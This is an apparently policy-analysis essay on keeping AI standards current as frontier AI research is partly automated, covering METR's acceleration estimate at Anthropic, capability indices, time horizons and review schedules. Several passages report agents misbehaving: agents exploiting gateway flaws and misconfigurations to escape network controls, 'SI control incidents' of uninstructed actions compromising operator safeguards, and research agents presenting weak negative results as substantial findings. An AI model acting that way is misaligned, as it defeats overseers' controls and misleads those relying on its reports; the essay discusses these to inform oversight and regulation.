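# Keeping AI Standards Current When Frontier Research Is Partly Automated

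## What has to be kept current, and what automated research changes

AI standards are written requirements and benchmarks of good practice for organisations that develop artificial intelligence. They include the technical provisions of statutes, codes of practice that companies sign, guidance from government agencies and the specifications of standards bodies. Many of the newer ones concern frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Drafters know that standards go out of date, so they often set a date to review them.

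Frontier developers use AI to do part of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. This practice is called automated AI research. If the resulting models speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in October that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. How badly this affects a standard depends on the type of document, and some parts are affected more than others.

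### The kinds of standard and who writes them

| Kind | Example | Author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | California's SB 53; the EU's AI Act | A legislature | Binding |
| Code of practice | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the EU AI Office as convener | Voluntary to sign; a signatory can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Official guidance | US practices for AI incidents, October 2026 | Government agencies | Voluntary |
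| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI systems | Expert committees | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |

In the United States, the states have moved first on frontier AI legislation. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They write that the law relies on frontier companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. The European Union legislated centrally with the AI Act of 2024. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

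The specialist national bodies in Washington and London write guidance and run tests but do not issue binding rules. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established the former US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In line with an executive order that has agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of the same name lists its tasks as helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, and leading evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press put the center's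 budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It still publishes guidance, such as the October practices.

AISI, the British counterpart, is a directorate of a government department. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that AISI tests models before deployment under voluntary agreements. It hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

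Other bodies write those formal standards. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national standards bodies vote on the text. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. The European Commission has asked them for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Once it officially cites such a standard, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In the United States, NIST's AI consortium prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards for submission to private-sector-led standardisation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

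Material moves between the four kinds, usually towards more legal force. In October 2023 the British government encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and set out what those policies might contain in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Two years later California required the largest developers by law to publish a safety framework. Voluntary guidance can also gain force without legislation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that the October incident practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If that is right, an outdated guidance document can do harm long after the people who wrote it have lost interest in it.

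### Which parts go out of date

Broad duties stay current longest. SB 53's core duty requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty names no technique, so a new technique cannot make it obsolete. The details that can go out of date are in the company's framework instead. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed those frameworks need to be among the design choices California faces as it implements the law.

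Definitions tend to hold for years and then fail to cover a new kind of case. In the US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, the computer system or its information is the target. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. They had to add a term, "SI control incident", because the older definition, though still accurate for the events it was written for, did not cover incidents in which the AI system is the source. The National Law Review reports that an SI control incident occurs when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an outsider tricked the agent into the action, it counts as instructed and falls outside the term.

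Thresholds become outdated more steadily. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and California set its line for frontier models at 10^26. These counts are a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes whenever training methods improve, which AI now helps to bring about. Suppose a worrying capability takes 3 × 10^25 operations to produce. If better methods cut the need fivefold, the next model with the same capability takes 6 × 10^24. That is below the European line, so the model would not be classed as posing systemic risk unless the Commission designated it individually.

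Test methods can keep producing scores when they no longer measure what they should. A common safety test gives a model one harmful request and records whether it refuses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Current models use tools, work through many steps and keep track of long conversations, and a model that refuses at first may comply after a user has reframed the request several times. Such a model could still meet a standard that requires a 99% refusal rate on single prompts.

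Required safeguards become outdated as the models they are meant to contain become more capable. One of the October practices has developers run agents behind strict network allowlists, which permit connections only to approved addresses, and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. This works as long as the agent cannot find a flaw in the gateway. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. At least here, the drafters assume that any one barrier will fail, and they tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations".

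Finally, lists of what companies must report become outdated when they leave out new developments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that neither the EU code nor SB 53 did much to reveal how far companies had automated their research. A company could comply fully without disclosing, for example, how much computing power it uses for experiments that AI designed. But a list written into law is hard to change when understanding improves, and adding this item to one may lead companies to give their lawyers more say over what they share informally. Even so, British ministers plan to amend a pending cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

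Technology changes faster than the law and the institutions that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can control a technology but cannot foresee its effects; by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and much harder to control. Ziosi and colleagues restate this as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policy and late ones leave society exposed. Gary Marchant, who co-edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), attributed the gap to laws written for a static world and to legislatures, agencies and courts that had become slower. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), thought the picture of a race too crude and separated several problems that it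 lumps together: a new practice may need a new law, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. Her account is more useful for AI standards because each problem needs a different fix. The missing incident definition called for a new term, while the compute threshold needs a new number or a better proxy.

### What AI research consists of, and how much of it AI can do

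Most of the literature on the pacing problem takes the speed of technological progress as given. But AI contributes to the speed of its own progress, and how much depends on which parts of research it can do.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. Next, they design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. They then run the experiments, spreading large ones over many machines. They watch for signs of failure and sometimes intervene during a training run. Finally, they analyse the results, which leads to new ideas.

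Some of these stages have looked easier to automate than others. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. They thought coding, debugging and monitoring training runs would be the easiest to automate, and high-level planning and interpreting results the hardest. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought that agents would build and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within that time, while one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic ceiling.

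The optimists seem to have been closer to right about coding. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself. By early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. This evidence is testimony, some of it from people who sell the tools, and it concerns engineering. There is less evidence about research ideas, though Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

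"Automated" covers a range. At the low end, a researcher writes code with an assistant that suggests the next lines. Further along, the researcher hands over a bounded task, such as fixing a bug or running a set of experiments, and checks the results. A more capable system carries out a whole project, from question to analysis, and a human reviews the work before anyone relies on it. At the far end, AI systems drive the entire process. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company can be at several of these points at once, with agents doing its engineering and humans choosing its research directions.

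Regulators may get little warning of full automation. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering, through conducting experiments and ideation, up to strategy and leadership. Full automation requires automating the highest-level tasks, and they warn that data on those tasks may not appear until shortly before it happens.

### Two ways automation could defeat a standard

Automation could shorten the time available to respond to new technology. Working out what a technology does and how to respond already takes years, as Chan and colleagues point out, and human institutions may not speed up just because research does. If progress doubled in speed, the two years spent drafting a standard would bring as much change as four years did before. Outsiders might also learn of that change late, since frontier developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

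People disagree about whether research will speed up that much, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows why. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If AI does half the work ten times faster, the whole goes only 1.8 times faster, and even infinite speed on that half would only double the overall speed. At 90% of the work, the same tenfold speedup gives 5.3. The overall gain therefore depends heavily on the tasks that stay with humans. People who expect an explosion think AI will soon take over those tasks too. Sceptics answer that the remaining tasks differ in kind from the ones AI already does well, that computing power will run short, or that progress will keep creating new work that only humans can do. The Georgetown participants could not settle the matter, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data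 will settle it in advance, because each side can explain evidence that seems to favour the other.

The second danger is that, even if research doesn't speed up, automation could change the research process until rules written for human researchers no longer fit it. Under the October practices, for instance, developers assess the risk before starting a training run or an evaluation, and begin only when the leadership is satisfied. Executives can keep up with these assessments when people plan the experiments. Once agents propose and launch experiments around the clock, either the executives delay the experiments or their approval becomes a formality. The practices already allow one assessment to cover several runs.

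Other rules also depend on human researchers, but less visibly. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which depends on employees being close enough to the work to notice them. Testing before release is based on the assumption that the danger begins with release, but a company can use a model internally (internal deployment) months earlier. Toner and colleagues add that internal deployment outside the EU may not be covered by the AI Act at all.

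Some of these changes would help a regulator. AI systems leave logs, written reasoning and other intermediate records, which can make their work easier to audit than the equivalent human work, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. Chan and colleagues therefore leave open whether automation will widen or narrow the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. But someone has to write a rule requiring those records. A committee that meets every month could still fail to do so, and leave in force a sign-off procedure written for researchers who no longer run the experiments.

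## Measuring how fast the frontier moves and how much of that is due to AI

A standards body needs two measurements to tell whether automated research is leaving it less time to respond. The first is the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. A factor of 2 means models are improving twice as fast as they were then. The second is how much of the acceleration AI caused. The cause matters because a speed-up from a better training method, for example, may happen only once, whereas one caused by AI may lead to another through the better models it produces.

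The AI share is the portion of the extra speed that AI caused, but it is easy to misread as the portion of the research that AI did. If a company improves its models at twice the old rate and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, simple subtraction implies that the company would still be improving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

### How to compute an acceleration factor

The calculation starts from a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark is little use for measuring a trend over several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to full marks. One widely used index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark, choosing the values that best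 fit all the known results. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

The units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so calling GPT-5 15% better is meaningless. But an analyst can still compare the rates of progress in two periods by dividing the points gained per year in one by the points gained per year in the other, because the units cancel.

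To measure acceleration, the analyst plots each model's score against its date, picks a break date, and fits one straight line to the models before the break and another to those after it. If the earlier line rises by b₁ points a year and the later one by b₂, the acceleration factor is b₂ / b₁.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, and its April 2026 figures show how much the measured acceleration can depend on the choice of break date. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The later break left only two months of releases after it, so one large jump, to Claude Mythos Preview, almost entirely determined the 67.4 slope.

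Choosing the break after looking at the data makes this worse, because analysts tend to put it just before a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a partial remedy. It fits several candidate curves to each of four capability measures, then compares how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. A curve that bends only because of noise does badly on that test.

The answer also depends on which models are counted. An analyst can count every developer's models or only one company's, and can include or leave out unreleased models. A single company may speed up because it is catching up with rivals, while the frontier as a whole moves no faster.

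The measured acceleration also depends on the index. If companies are concentrating on coding, an index with many coding tasks will show more acceleration than one that leans towards mathematics. Every version assumes that a point is equally hard to gain anywhere on the scale. If points are easier to gain near the top, the factor will exceed 1 even if research has not sped up.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

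The most detailed attempt at both measurements is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

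METR saw data that outsiders normally don't see. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently past models learned, training compute, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public material from the published version, and it took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark estimate more thoroughly than the judgements around it.

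METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing also on the interviews and internal data, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for doubts about the index as well as the scatter of scores around the trend line.

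Press accounts tend to omit two details. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe the company as working around twice as fast as a year ago, but METR's comparison is with the average over nineteen months, during which the pace may have varied. The judgement also covers only "well-specified tasks", meaning those with a clear definition of success that a program or another model can grade.

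Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Adding other developers' models lowers the factor from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores suggested, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so that including their scores distorts the trend without undermining the 1.9 estimate.

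METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the factor of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document it publishes with a model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not yet released. The difference is small next to the confidence interval, but it shows how much an estimate of this kind depends on the last few models in the series.

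METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too high or too low. It may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A low starting rate inflates the acceleration factor even when the later rate is correct. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, further automation could add to the pace, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The team also disagreed about how to read the evidence.

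Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Why the public index looks different

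Outsiders who relied on Epoch AI's index would have missed the change. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no further speed-up. It did find a speed-up in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 using its other method. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it.

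| Models counted | Index | Break | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models from all developers | Epoch's ECI | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2, with no later break |
| Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's pooled with other developers' | METR's variant of the analysis | October 2025 | 1.4 |

Unreleased models may account for much of the difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three in METR's data, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. None could appear in a public index that ended in August. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the newer internal models rule this out. If so, Epoch's line should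 steepen once Anthropic releases them or similar models. A body that follows only public scores will learn of an acceleration some months late, and the lag will grow if companies hold models back longer.

The indices also contain different tests. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's diverged. His best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics largely determines the top scores on Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents matter more to AI research than mathematics does. That is sensible for early warning of automated research, but neither index measures what a standard on, say, biological misuse would address.

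A less comfortable explanation is that Anthropic was late to a speed-up OpenAI had already had. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast and took over the frontier, while Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in Epoch's public scores without any internal models. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (training in which the model tries problems and learns from which attempts succeed).

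METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If a new training method caused the acceleration, the slope should change once and then stay constant over the following year, as apparently happened at OpenAI. If AI is doing more of the research with each generation of models, the slope should keep rising. METR says some growth rates have recently increased again, which favours continued acceleration, but a few months of scores from a handful of models are too little data to distinguish a curve from a straight line with some noise.

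### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026. Lorica calls this estimate tentative, and it is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR couldn't observe the same year at Anthropic without AI, so it had to rely on ruling out other causes and on what staff told it.

It began with the most obvious rival explanation, computing power. For years, companies have trained each generation of models with more compute than the last, so the earlier rate already includes the effect of that steady increase. Training compute could have caused a break only if it had started growing faster. METR, which saw the company's figures, is confident that this was not the cause. The finding surprised METR, which had reasoned that progress has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so a large acceleration would require remarkable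 growth in some other input. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Staff estimates point the same way but are hard to interpret. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Even if the employees were right, Amdahl's law would reconcile their figure with METR's, since a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work, with none on the rest, doubles the overall pace.

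There are good reasons to distrust such self-reports. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR had experienced software developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed they had worked faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools, and reported two problems in a February 2026 update. Cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 had changed who took part, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up by then, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. So the best method for measuring AI's effect on an individual's work is becoming unusable as the work changes.

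The sharpest challenge to the 80% concerns a different kind of compute. Researchers need it for experiments as well as for training the final model, and METR's statement covers only training. Karthik Tadepalli took this up on 28 November in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

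If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so the company gains by giving them K times as much compute to test them. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the additional compute.

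The result depends on compute costing the same however much Anthropic uses. That is unlikely, because the company has to buy more chips or take them away from training and serving customers. The more each additional chip costs, the fewer Anthropic will add and the larger AI's share will be. Tadepalli admits this weakness but thinks costs would have to rise very steeply to restore the full 80%. By the same equation, if R&D compute stayed on its old path, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive (2 to the power 1/0.55) to double the rate of progress. That is well above anything METR's trials have measured and well below what respondents claimed in the Slack polls.

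Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic added compute because AI had made it worth adding, so METR could fairly call the whole gain an effect of AI. The split between compute and AI labour still matters to a government considering a limit on experiment compute, which Tadepalli favours. Such a limit would slow the acceleration if much of it runs through experiment compute, but would do less if AI labour accounts for nearly all of it. According to Naam's summary in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but leaves open how much came from AI.

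### What agents can do without researchers

METR's informants said that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own. An independent experiment from the summer of 2026 gives some idea why. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

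This design avoids problems with the usual tests. Benchmarks of research ability measure how much an agent improves a fixed number, such as the speed of a training run, but not whether it can choose what to try or judge when an approach has failed. Anonymous peer review of AI-written papers tests those skills, but reviewers are inconsistent, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. In this design, the agent cannot look up the answer, and an author who has spent months on the same question is harder to fool than a reviewer.

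The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In both cases, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. They stopped with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

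Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a badly built agent probably doesn't explain them. Both models have since had successors, though, and a result about judgement in mid-2026 may not hold for long.

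The experiment doesn't contradict a factor of 2. A company can go a good deal faster if agents take over the engineering and humans keep choosing the questions, which is roughly what METR's informants described. But the rejections count against the idea that agents could then take over whole projects. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon do the research itself, and Kirgis and colleagues count a 2026 paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham among them.

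### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon was the usual measure of how fast AI was improving before the dispute over indices. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

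METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*. Because horizons grow exponentially, the two rates should be compared by their logarithms, which gives an acceleration factor of about 2. This agrees well with Epoch's figure for the break in 2024.

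The measure stops working once models succeed at nearly all the tasks. The halfway point then lies beyond the longest tasks, so its position depends on a few failures and the shape of the fitted curve. In May 2026, METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above that. Longer tasks would help, but finding out how long each one takes means paying skilled people to spend days on it. Joel Becker of METR had said earlier that the group was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, referring to the very wide range around Claude Opus 4.6 (Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*). On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of public models whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder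 to measure.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale rather than the models.

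A horizon measured on benchmarks also overstates what happens in real work. Naam compares it with data OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real tasks are often ambiguous, and a specialist who knows the code works much faster than the people METR timed. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

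OpenAI's figures look quite different at a lower success rate. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. An 80% horizon barely reflects that change, since the agents are still far below 80% on tasks of that length. The better measure depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% figure or a higher one, while a researcher who can discard failed attempts benefits greatly from a 46% success rate.

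### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A factor of 2 could be as far as it goes. For AI to keep speeding up its own development, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though the easy improvements go first. Growth economists have a standard way to describe the contest. Let A be the quality of AI software, and let β measure how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With Greenblatt's exponents,

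growth rate of A ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45 × A^(−β).

Suppose that AI does all the research labour and that this labour grows in proportion to A. If compute stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.55 − β). As the software improves, this rate rises if β is below 0.55 and falls if β is above 0.55. If the company can also expand its compute in proportion to A, the threshold for β rises to 1.

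The difference between fixed and growing compute is large for values of β in between. With β at 0.7 and fixed compute, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 10%, and the feedback loop fades out. If compute keeps pace, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 23%, so growth keeps accelerating. While humans still do part of the research, AI labour grows more slowly than A, which makes the condition for sustained acceleration harder to meet.

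Nobody knows β well. The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from other industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For AI software, Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that returns were more likely than not high enough for progress to accelerate, at least if a shortage of compute did not limit it. Their sources measure efficiency gains while compute was also growing fast, so it is difficult to tell how much of the progress came from better ideas and how much from having more chips for experiments.

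A more immediate argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning. It started as a tiny part of the cost of training, so companies could increase it enormously while adding little to the total. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in October 2025 that they had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by a million. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizon growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Epoch's index had not shown the slowdown by the autumn of 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

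Another reason for doubt is that capability indices consist mostly of tasks where a program can check the answer, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A program can't check whether a research question was well chosen, and the result may take months to judge. The index could therefore keep rising at twice the old rate while the agents' research judgement improved slowly. By Amdahl's law, the human part of the work would then limit how fast research advances.

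But these limits ought to be visible from inside a company, and METR looked for them. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. Mowshowitz combines this with a naive extrapolation of the trend and concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That goes well beyond the evidence. METR found that progress can continue, which doesn't imply that it will keep accelerating, and ample experiment compute is what we would expect if Tadepalli's explanation were right. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge it. METR says it is not confident in the assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

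## Comparing the pace with the review calendar

A standards body can calculate how much progress, measured at the old rate, occurs between versions of a standard if it knows the acceleration factor, the interval between reviews, and the time from the start of a review until the revision takes effect. Statutes and committee rules usually fix the interval between reviews, but they seldom limit how long a revision may take.

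### The review intervals in force

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* regulation (2026) amended much of the AI Act in July but did not change the Act's review clauses. These are in Article 112, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in a marked-up text of the Act.

| Standard | What the review covers | Interval | What it produces |
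|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | Yearly | Findings for Parliament and Council |
| EU AI Act | Headings of the high-risk list, transparency rules, supervision | By August 2028, then every four years | A report |
| EU AI Act | The whole Act | By August 2029, then every four years | A report, with a proposal to amend where appropriate |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The code | The Act sets none | The AI Office encourages a review "as appropriate" |
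| ISO/IEC standards, such as 42001 | The whole document | Five years at most | A vote to confirm, revise or withdraw |
| California's SB 53 | Three definitions | Yearly, from January 2027 | Recommendations to the legislature |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The whole Act | Yearly, from January 2029 | A report with any recommended updates |

Europe's yearly review covers uses such as screening job applicants, and practices that the Act bans outright, but not frontier models. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the first scheduled review that includes them is the evaluation of the whole Act, due in August 2029. Article 112 also requires the Commission to evaluate voluntary "codes of conduct" every three years, but these are for lower-risk systems and are separate from the code of practice that frontier developers sign.

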